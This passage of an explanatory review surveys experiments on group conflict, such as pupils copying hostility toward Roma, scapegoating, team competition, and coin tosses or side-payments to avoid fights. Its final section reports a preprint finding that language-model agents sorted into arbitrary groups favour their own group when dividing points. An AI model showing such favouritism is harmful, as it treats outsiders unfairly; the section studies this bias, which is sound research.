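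Another problem is that researchers can only test survivors, and in villages they mostly test people who stayed or came back. The civil war temporarily displaced half of Sierra Leone's population. If bereaved people who felt little attachment to their village tended not to return, the bereaved who remained would look unusually devoted to their neighbours even if the war had changed nobody.

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer et al., 2016), a review, reports that war survivors cooperate more in case after case, including in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Burundi, and that this can persist for many years. But the evidence is mostly about cooperation in general. Some of the earlier studies measured voting or taking part in local projects. In Burundi, people who had experienced violence shared more with anonymous neighbours, who may or may not have belonged to their own group. Such findings fit equally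 well whether survivors became kinder to everyone or only to their own group.

### Copying a hostile classmate

The experiments with war survivors measured lasting attitudes, but ethnic violence often spreads within days among people who had been living together peacefully. This suggests that people may be copying one another. Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Social contagion of ethnic hostility* with 327 pupils aged 13 to 15 in eastern Slovakia. All were from the Slavic majority and went to school within five kilometres of a settlement of Roma, Europe's largest ethnic minority.

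Two players each had €2 and could pay 20 cents to destroy €1 of the other's money. They decided at the same time and never met. The pupils knew only that the other player was one of twenty young people from a distant school, whose names were typical of either the majority or Roma. Every pupil played against both kinds of opponent.

The new element was that many pupils decided in front of two classmates. The three faced the same choice one after another, in random order, and each saw what the earlier ones had done. The table shows how many pupils chose to destroy.

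| What the pupil had seen | Majority opponent | Roma opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **One classmate, who left the money alone** | 23% | 19% |
| **One classmate, who destroyed** | 51% | 77% |
| **Two classmates, at least one of whom left the money alone** | 29% | 18% |
| **Two classmates, who both destroyed** | 67% | 88% |

Seeing one destructive classmate instead of a peaceful one raised destruction by 28 points when the opponent belonged to the majority and by 58 points when the opponent was Roma. With two classmates, the increases were 38 and 70 points. The larger effect for Roma opponents is statistically reliable (*p* = 0.02 with one classmate and *p* = 0.04 with two), although each comparison involves only about 75 pupils. Some of the apparent copying could be pupils in a hostile class making the same choice independently, because classmates tend to think alike. The results hold when the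 analysis allows for differences between schools, which makes this less likely to be the main explanation.

The pupils who chose first, and so had nobody to copy, did not discriminate. Pupils who saw a destructive classmate were no more likely than these first movers to destroy a majority opponent's money, which implies that about half of the first movers, or slightly more, destroyed money. Most of the influence on how pupils treated their own group therefore came from peaceful classmates, who made them less destructive. Peaceful classmates had just as strong an effect when the opponent was Roma, and only the effect of hostile classmates depended on the opponent's ethnicity.

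The high starting rate may reflect fear or a wish to get ahead as much as spite, since opponents could destroy money too. The pupils did suspect Roma opponents of more hostility. Destruction was also cheap. Only one of the three classmates' decisions counted, and it applied to all three, so a pupil's own choice cost at most about 7 cents on average.

Since one decision applied to everyone in the trio, a pupil who saw a classmate destroy knew what the classmate wanted and may have copied to oblige. Pupils may also have worried about what their friends would say later. Bauer and colleagues favour a third explanation, that social norms about harming Roma are more fragile. To test it, they asked 204 other pupils from the same region how acceptable others in their school would find destruction, and paid them for guessing correctly. At least three quarters of the answers were on the unacceptable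 side of the scale. When the pupils heard that the player had first seen a classmate destroy, the share rating destruction acceptable rose by 11 percentage points for a Roma target and by 5 for a majority target.

This agrees with the explanation but supports it only weakly. The difference between the two increases is not statistically reliable on this measure (*p* = 0.16), though it is on some others. Hostile examples also shifted what people think is acceptable by only 11 points, compared with 58 points for what they do. Most of the effect on behaviour must therefore come from something other than changed opinions, such as wanting to please friends or learning from them what Roma are supposedly like. Pupils who seldom mix with Roma have more to learn, rightly or wrongly, from how a classmate treats Roma.

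### Punishing a bystander for someone else's offence

Before people can copy a harmful act, someone has to start it. *Shifting Punishment on Minorities*, by Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2023), studies one way this might happen: scapegoating, or taking out a grievance on someone who had nothing to do with it. The design adds a fourth person to the third-party punishment game. Three people, A, B and C, had each earned €8 for some work. A could then destroy €0, €2, €4, €6 or €8 of B's money, but gained nothing by doing so. C played no part in this. An observer with €9 could not take money from A in this task, but could pay 10 cents for every euro they wanted to take from C.

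The observers were 337 majority students aged 18 to 23. B always belonged to the majority, while A and C could each be majority or Roma. The observers could tell which from sets of twenty photographs. They said in advance what they would do for each amount A might destroy. A would never hear what happened to C, so taking C's money could not teach A anything.

When A destroyed nothing, observers took almost nothing from C, the bystander, whether C was Roma or not. For every euro that A destroyed, they took about 8 cents more from a majority C and about 16 cents more from a Roma C (*p* = 0.002). If A destroyed all of B's €8, that adds up to roughly 65 cents from a majority C and €1.30 from a Roma C. In a separate task where observers could punish A, they took €5.23 from A on average. Overall, 23% of the observers shifted some punishment onto a bystander.

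Collective blame, in which a Roma bystander is punished for what another Roma did, wouldn't explain why observers were also harder on Roma bystanders when A belonged to the majority, since the harm had then come entirely from within the observers' own group. Standing dislike of Roma doesn't fit well either, because observers could have taken a Roma bystander's money at any time. Each task had only a one in ten chance of counting, so taking a euro cost an observer about a cent on average. The Swiss supporters paid much more to take money from rivals, and did so even when the rivals had cooperated.

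About half of the younger pupils who chose first destroyed money when it cost them 20 cents a euro, whereas the students facing a harmless bystander took almost nothing at 10 cents a euro. The two groups differed in age and in whether classmates were watching, but the most important difference is that the bystander could not retaliate. Much of the destruction among the pupils may have been a defence against opponents who could.

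Bauer and colleagues also ran the experiment with 484 young Roma adults. These observers took money from bystanders too, but no more from majority bystanders than from Roma ones. That would fit the old idea that people find it easier to take out their anger on a weaker group with a bad reputation. But the difference between majority and Roma observers is only marginally significant (*p* = 0.053), and all the experimenters belonged to the majority, which may have made Roma observers more careful.

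Three explanations for the students' behaviour remain. Seeing an injustice may make people angry enough to act on a hostility that they normally control. It may make harming others feel more acceptable, so that people can do it and still feel decent. Or observers may resent that a bystander who keeps €8 ends up better off than a fellow Slovak who loses everything. Majority bystanders had the same advantage over the victim, so this resentment would have to be stronger when the bystander is Roma, perhaps because observers associate Roma with poverty and welfare payments and think that they deserve less. The photographs showed ethnicity and also suggested poverty, so the experiment can't show which the observers were reacting to.

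## Deciding together or for others: teams and delegates

The Slovak pupils who decided in threes did not have to agree, because one of their three choices was picked at random and applied to them all. Experimenters use the word "group" for this arrangement, for a team that has to settle on one choice, and for people who leave the choice to a representative. The difference matters because someone who chooses alone inside a group can hide among the others or let them pay, as the low spenders in the Nottingham contests did. In a team that must agree, a member who wants to do harm has to say so and persuade the rest. A representative can spend other people's money but may have to explain the result to them.

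### Why groups compete more than individuals

Psychologists have mostly compared groups with individuals in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 such comparisons and found that groups generally compete more than individuals, meaning they more often choose what benefits them at the other side's expense. Psychologists call this gap the discontinuity effect.

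People may compete out of greed or fear. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, used a prisoner's dilemma in which every payoff is 20 points higher than in the Swiss game. Two cooperators get 60 each, and two competitors get 40 each. A player who competes against a cooperator gets 80 and leaves the other with 20. A greedy player competes to get 80 instead of 60, and a fearful one competes to avoid getting 20 instead of 40. Competing gains 20 points in either case, so the choice alone doesn't show the player's motive.

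Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues found a larger gap between groups and individuals when the conflict of interest was severe, when each group made a joint decision, and when participants could talk freely. The gap was also larger against an opponent who always cooperated than against one who responded in kind, which soon makes competing unprofitable. Nobody has reason to fear an opponent who always cooperates, so greed probably explains why groups exploit such an opponent more than individuals do.

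Researchers have also varied the number of people on each side, reasoning that more opponents should increase fear and more teammates should increase greed. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments in which cooperation was highest when one person faced one other, lowest when three faced three, and in between when one faced three or three faced one. Both fear and greed therefore seem to reduce cooperation, although having more opponents could also have other effects. For example, a lone player may feel less guilty about taking money from three people than from one.

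Wildschut and Insko list several reasons why people might be greedier in a group. Teammates can support each other in a selfish choice, and it is harder to tell who was responsible for it. Members may also feel obliged to compete for their group, or tell themselves that they are competing for the others' benefit.

### Answering to teammates

Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, tested the idea that people compete because they think their group expects it. They recruited 236 female students at the University of Southampton. Each student talked for a minute by video with an opponent across the laboratory and then made one choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Some students played for themselves. The others belonged to groups of three that would share their earnings equally, though each member still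 chose alone.

Some students also expected to meet the two people on their own side afterwards and discuss what they had done. The rest expected to leave separately, with nobody knowing their choice.

| | Individuals who competed | Group members who competed |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected to discuss the choice** | 14% | 50% |
| **Choice stayed private** | 17% | 26% |

The gap between groups and individuals was 36 percentage points when students had to face their teammates and 9 when they didn't, and the 9-point gap could easily be due to chance. The effect of accountability on the gap is only just significant (*p* = 0.041).

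About half of the students in groups believed that their teammates wanted them to compete, whether or not their choice was private, but they acted on this belief much more often when they expected to meet. They were probably mistaken about their teammates. In the private version, students guessed on average that 57% of their teammates would compete, but only 26% did. Students playing for themselves also overestimated how many others on their side would compete, guessing 38% when the true figure was 17%.

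The students who could hide from their teammates competed less, which seems to contradict the idea that people compete more in groups because they can hide there. But these students could not hide from their opponent, who had just seen and spoken to them, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who can hide from the person they harm.

Groups can be more competitive than individuals even without discussion. Wildschut and Insko told some of their 398 students that they belonged to a group of about ten, and that a majority vote would decide the group's choice. Although these students never met or talked, they competed more than students who played for themselves. The gap was about the same whether or not one side had more power.

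The powerful players competed more than the others, whether they played as individuals or for a group. The payoffs may explain this. A powerful player got 50 points whether both sides cooperated or both competed, while players of equal power each got 20 points fewer if both competed than if both cooperated. The students with power may have become more ruthless, or they may simply have noticed that they had less to lose.

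### Harm under cover of a group

Players can earn money by competing in the prisoner's dilemma, so the game can't show whether groups make people more willing to do harm for its own sake. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which harming the other player always costs money. Two players have €10 each, and either can pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of the other's. The participants were 795 students at two universities in eastern Slovakia.

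Bauer and colleagues focused mainly on what students chose to do if the other player had left their money alone. Neither retaliation nor fear can explain destruction in that case. The table shows how many students, or groups of students, chose to destroy.

| Who decided | Destroyed |
|---|---|
| **One student, alone** | 4% |
| **Each of three strangers, with chance picking whose choice counted and nobody learning whose it was** | 13% |
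| **Each of three students sitting together, who would see one another's choices** | 7% |
| **Three students who had to agree after four minutes' discussion** | 2% |

Students were about three times as likely to harm someone who had done nothing to them when their choice was hidden in a group. Bauer and colleagues think a few people have an urge to harm others but normally restrain it to avoid seeing themselves as people who do such things. In their view, this restraint weakens when three people share a decision and nobody knows whose choice counted.

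They considered several other explanations. Students might have destroyed money to please their groupmates, but 46% of those in the hidden groups expected both groupmates to leave the money alone, and only 7% expected both to destroy it. If belonging to a group had set students against the other group, destruction should have been highest among the students who sat together and could see who their groupmates were, but they destroyed less than the strangers. People in groups might also prefer doing something to doing nothing. Bauer and colleagues tested this in a later experiment by letting people change the colour of an emoticon, and people in groups were no more likely to do so.

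A problem with the student experiment is that a group's choice affected three people on the other side, so a spiteful student could do three times as much damage for the same 50 cents. In a pilot, though, groups destroyed about as often when their target was one person. It is harder to rule out that students were trying to get ahead, since paying 50 cents to destroy €5 leaves a player €4.50 richer than the other. *Anti-social Behavior in Groups*, the first version of the paper by Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, described the destructive choice as improving the relative position of one's own group.

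### How large the effect is among adults

Bauer and colleagues repeated the comparison between lone and hidden choices online with 4,243 Slovak adults, using smaller sums. Destruction of a harmless player's money rose from 13% to 21%, and the increase appeared in nearly every age, income and political group. Because of a misunderstanding, the survey company did not assign people to the two versions purely at random, but the two samples looked alike on everything the researchers measured.

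The next experiment, in 2022, gave participants a more balanced choice. Each could pay 20 cents to destroy €1 of another person's money, pay the same to give that person an extra €1, or do nothing. The other person had no decision to make. Among the 1,689 adults in this version, 3.3% of those who chose alone destroyed money, compared with 5.2% of those in hidden groups (*p* = 0.050). About 15% of lone participants and 12% of those in groups paid to help, a difference that could be due to chance.

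The effect of hiding in a group went in the same direction each time, but in the version that left the fewest other explanations, it was about two people in a hundred.

Destruction among lone participants fell from 13% to 3.3%, a larger difference than any effect of groups. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people destroy more when harm is the only thing they can do. But when they tested this with another 808 people, 4% destroyed without the helpful option and 3.2% with it, which is not a reliable difference. The other person had no decision to make in either version. It seems more likely that people in the earlier experiment saw the other player as an opponent because that player could have harmed them. The samples and the years also differed, so this is a guess.

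Adolescents were much more destructive. In pilot experiments in 2013, 29% of pupils deciding alone in eastern Slovakia and 44% in rural Uganda chose to destroy the money of a harmless player. Pupils chose destruction even more often when privately stating what they wanted their group to do. But those pupils knew that a group discussion would follow, so some may have chosen their answers to influence it.

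### When people have to agree

Groups of three students who talked and then made one decision hardly ever destroyed money. This is partly because a majority vote would block most students who want to destroy it. If 13% want to and groups form at random, at least two members want to in only about 5% of groups. Discussion seems to have reduced destruction further. When most members of a group had wanted to leave the money alone, 98% of groups did so. In the few groups where most members had wanted to destroy it, 89% changed their minds.

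The same students also played a prisoner's dilemma in which taking €4 from the other player earned €2. Here, agreement had the opposite effect. When the other side had cooperated, 46% of students in hidden groups took the money, compared with 55% of groups that decided together. After discussion, more than twice as many groups switched to taking the money as switched to cooperating.

Teammates therefore did support each other in selfish choices, but only in profitable ones. This fits a review of economic experiments, *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012), which concludes that groups are more likely than individuals to do what standard game theory predicts. Wildschut and Insko also cite experiments in which groups dividing money demanded a larger share than individuals did, in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game.

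Whether joint decisions do more good than harm depends on the game. In the Slovak experiment, each act of destruction wasted €5.50 and each act of taking wasted €2. Compared with hidden choices, joint decisions cut destruction by 11 percentage points, saving about 60 cents per decision, and raised taking by 9 points, wasting about 18 cents. If the stakes in the prisoner's dilemma had been high enough, joint decisions would have done more harm than good. Students always made the joint decision last, so practice may explain part of the difference.

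### Teams that bid as one

Most people spend more in a contest than someone who cares only about money should, so a more self-interested player wastes less. *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests* (Sheremeta and Zhang, 2009) found that groups bid 25% less than individuals and earned significantly more. This may be partly because groups made less risky choices, as they did in simple lotteries. Groups also learned to bid lower by talking with one another.

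To see how a 25% cut in spending affects gains, suppose two rivals compete for 100 points. In equilibrium, each spends 25. Individuals competing against each other typically overspend by 72%, which would raise each rival's spending to 43 points and leave an average gain of 7. If both cut their spending by a quarter, to about 32 points, their average gain would rise to 18.

Members of the Nottingham teams spent separately, but letting them talk would not necessarily have reduced the conflict between teams. By the last five rounds, the teams without fines were spending less than a team that maximised its joint earnings would have spent. If they had been able to agree on a plan and stick to it, they might well have spent more on the conflict.

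Talking makes some conflicts worse. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015), in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, note that communication within groups has increased competition between them and lowered efficiency. In a coordination game, people do best by matching what their teammates do, and talking helps them settle on the same high level of effort. Attackers in De Dreu's contests likewise won more often when they could see what their teammates had already contributed. Communication can help a group reduce fighting or attack more effectively, depending on what the group wants.

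What teammates talk about may also matter. In *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, Bruner, Cox and colleagues had paired teammates send each other suggested bids and messages. Messages that emphasised winning were the best predictor of overbidding, apart from people's beliefs about what others would bid. The messages may not have caused the higher bids, because someone who badly wants to win will both write about winning and bid a lot.

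### Choosing for others

A representative's incentives depend on who pays for the team's tokens. The following calculation uses the Nottingham rules, under which each of the four members of the winning team gets 1,000 points, but has one member buy all of a team's tokens. It assumes that both teams use the same kind of representative and that representatives care only about their own money.

| Who pays for the tokens | Tokens each team buys |
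|---|---|
| **The representative alone** | 250 |
| **All four members equally** | 1,000 |
| **All four equally, and the representative gets a bonus of 1,000 for winning** | 2,000 |

When the team splits the bill, a token costs the representative only a quarter of a point, so it is worth buying more of them. The bonus doubles the representative's possible winnings, which doubles the spending again. Ordinary members would then gain nothing on average, because each would pay 500 points for an even chance of winning 1,000. A representative who got the bonus and paid none of the bill would spend as much as the rules allowed.

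Researchers have studied representatives' accountability more than their pay. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart describe an experiment in which group leaders played a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than both unaccountable leaders and individuals. In bargaining between groups, accountable representatives make fewer concessions, use more contentious tactics and are less likely to reach agreement.

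Representatives often assume that the people they represent want them to be tough. The Southampton students guessed that more than twice as many teammates would compete as actually did in private, which suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong. A representative who acts on such a guess could be more aggressive than most of the group. Representatives who could lose an election or a job might try even harder to look tough than the students, who had only a conversation to worry about. Telling representatives what members actually want might help, unless the members really do want a fight.

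Accountability can also make people less aggressive. The Slovak students destroyed less when their groupmates could see their choices, probably because they expected disapproval. Destruction cost the whole group money and earned it nothing, whereas competing in the prisoner's dilemma earned the group money. In both experiments, people who had to answer to their group seem to have done what they thought it would approve of. However, being seen by groupmates didn't clearly change how the Slovak students played the prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps being seen puts less pressure on people than expecting to discuss their choice.

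The table compares each way of deciding with individuals who choose for themselves.

| Who decides | Prisoner's dilemma | Paying to destroy money | Spending in a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each member separately** | more competition, especially if members answer to teammates | more harm if choices are hidden | more per team, less per person |
| **The members jointly** | more competition | no more harm, perhaps less | less when the group bids as one player |
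| **One member for the others** | more competition if the member answers to the group | little evidence | in theory, depends on who pays and who gets a bonus |

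## What has reduced destruction between groups

The Nottingham teams could not talk, so their experiment could not show whether planning together would have reduced or increased the conflict. Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012), in *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, tested this in a contest that groups repeated for a known number of rounds, with a prize that benefited every member of the winning group. Some groups could not communicate, some could talk only among themselves, and some could also talk to their rivals. Compared with groups that could not communicate, groups spent more on the conflict when they could talk only among themselves and less when they could also talk to their rivals.

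### Why private talk makes a contest worse

If four Nottingham teammates could agree on a plan, they would consider the value of all four of their prizes. Against an equally organised rival, they should therefore buy a team total of 1,000 tokens, compared with 250 if each member acted selfishly. The table shows each member's average earnings if teammates shared the cost equally, including the 1,000 points they start with.

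| | Rival team buys 250 | Rival team buys 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own team buys 250** | 1,438 | 1,138 |
| **Own team buys 1,000** | 1,550 | 1,250 |

The two teams are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by buying 1,000 whatever its rival does, but both are worse off when both do it. Free-riding within each team had been keeping them from the worst outcome, and private talk helps teammates stop free-riding.

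Groups that can talk to their rivals can take turns winning, as they did in Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori's experiment. Turn-taking avoids almost all the waste. Under the Nottingham rules, the team whose turn it was could buy a single token while the other bought none, and players would average about 1,500 points a round. But turn-taking only works when the prize is offered repeatedly, so it can't help two groups that want the same piece of land once.

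Bornstein (1999), *The Effects of Intra-Group Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, also found that private talk within groups increases fighting. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma between groups, a member who contributes helps teammates and harms the other group. People who couldn't talk gradually learned that contributing did not pay, while talk within the group raised contributions overall.

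Appointing leaders seems to have much the same effect as private talk. Heine and Riedl, in *Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest*, compared leaders who set an example with "transactional" leaders, who offer rewards for effort. Having a leader mostly increased contributions to the contest. A leader who helps a group coordinate therefore doesn't make it less aggressive, unless the leader also wants peace.

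### When a promise is enough

How much talking to the other side helps may depend on why the groups are fighting. In *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, Bornstein and Gilula compared a conflict caused purely by fear with one caused purely by greed. The payoffs below are invented and treat each group as one player, but they have the same structure as the two games.

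| What happens | Fear only (assurance game) | Greed only (chicken game) |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither group fights** | 3 | 2 |
| **Only your group fights** | 2 | 3 |
| **Only the other group fights** | 0 | 1 |
| **Both fight** | 1 | 0 |

In the assurance game, your group gains by fighting only if the other group will fight. If the others promise peace, you can believe them, because once they expect you to be peaceful, they would lose by attacking. In the chicken game, a promise of peace makes an attack more attractive, because a group that believes the promise earns 3 by attacking and 2 by leaving the others alone.

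The groups had three members each. They talked among themselves, met the other group, and talked among themselves again. Each member then decided privately whether to join the group's effort against the other side. In the assurance game, nobody joined, while in the chicken game 78% did, despite having had the same opportunity to make peace.

This result is unusually clear, but real conflicts seldom have only one cause. Greed was also present in Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori's contest, yet open talk did work there, perhaps because the groups met repeatedly and a group that gave way in one round could expect the prize in the next. Bornstein and Gilula's groups seem to have decided only once. Fear looks easier to address than greed, since the aggression in Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk's experiment also disappeared once the other group posed no threat.

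### A bargain both sides want and neither can trust

Suppose two rivals want a prize worth 100 francs that they can't divide. If they fight for it in a lottery contest, selfish players each spend 25 and gain 25 on average. If they toss a coin for it and accept the result, nobody spends anything and each gains 50 on average.

But once the coin has landed, the loser gets nothing by accepting the result and 25 on average by fighting. The winner, who would have received 100, then has to fight too and also gets 25 on average. Selfish players can foresee this before the toss, so they have no reason to expect the toss to settle anything. This is called the commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a bargain, but one side will later gain more by breaking it, and nobody can force that side to keep it.

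The same problem affects groups that take turns. Under the Nottingham rules, each member of the team whose turn it is to lose gets 1,000 points. If that team secretly buys 100 tokens against the other's single token, it wins 99% of the time, and its members average 1,965 points. If the other team retaliates and both sides then buy 1,000 tokens in every remaining round, breaking the truce is worth it with one or two rounds left after this one, but not with three or more. Each team has a reason to break the truce a little before it expects the other to. Among perfectly selfish teams, the truce would therefore unravel back to the first round, but the groups that could talk openly took turns anyway.

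### Accepting the toss of a coin

In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), 198 students faced the coin-toss problem with the amounts above, at 100 francs to the dollar. Each student played 30 rounds with the same partner. If either partner rejected the result of the toss, both went on to the contest.

In one version the toss happened automatically. In the others it happened only if both partners asked for it, and it was either free or cost them 5 francs each. The table gives averages for rounds 5 to 29 because behaviour was erratic in the first rounds and changed again at the end.

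| | Automatic toss | Free toss by choice | 5-franc toss by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toss took place** | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| **Loser accepted the result** | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| **Pair avoided a fight** | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| **Earnings per player** | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

More than half of losers accepted the result of the toss, although selfish losers would be expected never to do so. Playing with the same partner probably explains much of this. Accepting costs the loser 25 francs now, but each later round in which the pair keeps tossing is worth 25 francs more than a fight, so two more peaceful rounds are enough to come out ahead. Kimbrough and colleagues also looked for signs that losers feared revenge. They found no notable difference between what winners and losers spent when they fought, except in the 5-franc version, where losers spent reliably more.

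Kimbrough and colleagues emphasise the 78%. They think paying for the toss signals a willingness to cooperate, which a free request can't do, and that people who don't intend to accept a loss are less likely to pay. They suggest that designers of peace procedures find ways to make the parties invest in them. But the fee kept so many pairs away that four fifths of the rounds ended in a fight, compared with 59% when the toss was free. Their evidence supports using a fee to find out who is serious, but the fee led to more fights than tossing the coin for everybody.

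As a side effect of the fee, five pairs that never tossed the coin still earned over 90 francs between them per round, more than they could have earned by paying for every toss. They must have spent very little on the contest. If both partners spend 1 franc, each has an even chance of winning, as in a coin toss, and the pair keeps 98 francs. This arrangement is fragile because a partner who spent 9 francs instead of 1 would win nine times in ten and gain 81 francs on average instead of 49.

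A few students chose to fight even after winning the toss. They could have had the 100 francs without fighting, so the likely explanations are spite, enjoyment of the contest or a mistake. No more than one winner in twenty did this, and 9 of the 198 students accounted for 44 of the 76 cases. Such people would be a problem for any peace agreement, but they seem to be rare.

The experiment had no version without a toss, so it can't show how many francs the toss saved. It also provides little evidence about strangers or about what the students did after the hour was over.

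### Paying the other side to stay away

In Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, two players could fight over a prize of 60, but first one of them (the proposer) could offer the other (the responder) money to stay out. Selfish players who fought would each spend 15 and gain 15, so a selfish responder should accept 15 to stay out, which leaves the proposer with 45. This works only if the responder has to stay out after taking the money. Otherwise the responder should take it and fight anyway, so the proposer should offer nothing.

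The 104 students met a new, anonymous partner in each of 30 rounds. Some could not make offers, some could make offers that bound a responder who accepted, and some could make offers that a responder could accept and then ignore.

| | No offers | Binding offers | Non-binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair avoided a fight** | never | 68% | 14% |
| **Spending per player in a fight** | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
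| **Joint earnings (at most 60)** | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |

Students who had to fight wasted almost the entire prize. Binding offers saved most of it, and 87% of that gain came from avoiding fights altogether. The difference between 68% and 14% is the clearest measure here of the effect of making an agreement enforceable, because the students, the prize and the size of the possible payments were comparable and only enforceability changed.

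Non-binding offers helped more than theory predicts. Proposers made an offer in about two thirds of cases, although they could not hold the responder to it. By a rough count, at most a quarter of accepted payments led to peace. Most of the gain came from milder fights, and both players spent less when the responder had accepted money than when the responder had refused it. An offer may work as a friendly signal even when it does not prevent a fight. The evidence that offers made fights milder is only suggestive (*p* = 0.071 for non-binding offers).

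Even when offers were binding, responders rejected 32.5% of them, so about a third of the pairs still fought. The average rejected offer was 23.3, and a player who fought after a rejection gained only about 3.5 on average. By rejecting such an offer, the responder therefore lost about 20 points, and the proposer, who would have kept 36.7, lost about 33. Proposers were chosen by chance, and responders may have resented those who used this luck to claim the larger share. Responders accepted only 17% of offers below 20, but every offer above 40. Students who made low offers as proposers also tended to reject more offers as responders (a correlation of −0.38), so some may simply have liked to fight.

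People use such payments outside the laboratory. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite a survey by Laura Schechter in which 42% of rural households in Paraguay admitted giving gifts to potential thieves in the hope that they wouldn't steal. Those households meet the same people again, which should make the bargain safer than it was among the students. The coin tosses also suggest that repeated contact helps, since 58% of losers accepted an unenforceable result when they would keep meeting the same partner. But the two experiments differ in other ways, and a coin toss may seem fairer than a rival's offer.

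### When one side is stronger

A bargain also has to be worth more to each side than fighting. *Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and co-authors, 2014) models rivals of unequal strength who can agree beforehand to toss a coin instead of fighting. In the simplest example, each of the stronger player's francs counts as several in the lottery that decides a fight.

| Stronger player's francs count | Chance of winning a fight | Gain from fighting | Gain from a toss |
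|---|---|---|---|
| **the same** | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| **double** | 67% | 44 | 50 |
| **triple** | 75% | 56 | 50 |

In this example, the prize is 100 and both players spend the equilibrium amount. A player twice as strong as the rival still prefers the toss, while a player three times as strong prefers to fight. The weaker player would gain only about 6 from that fight and would much prefer a toss. *Resolving Conflict by a Random Device*, an earlier version of the paper, reports an experiment in which the toss prevented some, but not all, fights between players of similar strength. A fairer-looking procedure doesn't help weaker players if stronger ones can refuse it. The stronger player in the example might accept a toss weighted in their favour, but the weaker player may then object, as many responders did to low offers.

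All of these bargains were between individuals. In a group, any one member may be able to restart the fight, so every member would have to keep the agreement. If 58% of people accept a lost toss and members decide independently, only 11% of four-person teams would keep the peace. Teams that decide jointly would avoid this problem. But Charness and Sutter concluded in a review that groups come closer than individuals to what game theory predicts, so these teams might be quicker to take an unenforceable payment and fight anyway. They should also accept low binding offers more readily.

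### A harmless way to be loyal

Experimenters can also change what players can do in the game. This helps when people harm outsiders mainly because they have no other way to help their own side. For example, in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" in Repeated Interaction Between Groups*, Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein added the harmless pool described earlier after groups had already spent several rounds fighting. They found that it can end a conflict as well as prevent one, at least between groups created in the laboratory.

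It works less well between groups that are real enemies, since many of the mainstream party supporters who faced the far right still chose the harmful pool. People are less willing to choose an option that also benefits their opponents, and most football fans facing their arch-rival turned one down.

### Meeting the other side

People may also fight outsiders because they know nothing about them except their group. Bhaumik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Identity, Communication, and Conflict*, studied two-player contests in which players could learn whether a rival was a native or an immigrant, and could choose a personal characteristic of their own to share with the rival. They conclude that such communication may help reduce high-intensity conflict when rivals know each other's identity. Each player competed alone, so the experiment can't show whether sharing personal facts would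 still help if players discussed the contest with teammates who want to win.

Living together is a much stronger form of contact. In a field experiment in South Africa, Corno and colleagues (2022) found that sharing accommodation and interacting often led to more friendships between white and Black students. However, someone who likes a roommate may still distrust strangers from the roommate's group. Much of the violence between groups is between strangers, so a programme that changes only how acquaintances treat one another could leave the wider conflict unchanged.

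Contact might also improve how people treat strangers indirectly, when they learn from members of their own group about friendly dealings with outsiders. Psychologists call this extended contact and have linked it to better relations and less anxiety between groups. The Slovak pupils became much less destructive after seeing one classmate leave a Roma stranger's money alone, which gives some idea of how strong such influence could be. However, they were copying classmates' choices rather than hearing stories of friendship, and they copied hostile choices too.

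## Language-model agents sorted into groups

The Slovak pupils became far more destructive towards Roma strangers after watching one hostile classmate. In the October preprint *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) proposes a similar explanation for AI agents, that they favour their own group because they have watched its members favour one another.

Chen put eight agents, all running the same model, into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions. Chen varied from decision to decision whether the agent saw the log and whether it saw the group names, to measure the effect of each separately. The experiment covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models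 from Anthropic.

### What a label does when giving has a price

In the costless version of the task, an agent divides ten points between an insider and an outsider and receives nothing itself. In the costly version, the agent can also keep points for itself. Chen measures favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's. The label effect is the favouritism shown by an agent that sees the group names but no log. The history effect is the additional favouritism shown when the agent also sees the log.

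| | Giving costs nothing | Agent can keep points |
|---|---|---|
| **gpt-4.1-mini, label** | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| **gpt-4.1-mini, history** | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| **gpt-5.6-terra, label** | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| **gpt-5.6-terra, history** | 0.43 | 7.75 |

All twelve OpenAI models with a sizeable label effect in the costless version showed a much smaller one in the costly version, and the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. Every earlier experiment of this kind on language models that Chen could find had used a costless division, and Chen concludes that they greatly overstated the effect of labels.

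That conclusion is probably a little too strong, because an agent that keeps points has fewer left to divide unequally. In the version where agents could not keep points, a label effect of 6.23 means that the insider got about 8.1 points, or 81%, and the outsider 1.9. In a check on the wording of the prompt, apparently with the same model, agents that could keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. The insider must then have received roughly 4.3 of the other six points and the outsider 1.7, so the insider still got 72% of the points given away. The Michigan students who divided tokens without giving up any of their own gave insiders about two thirds.

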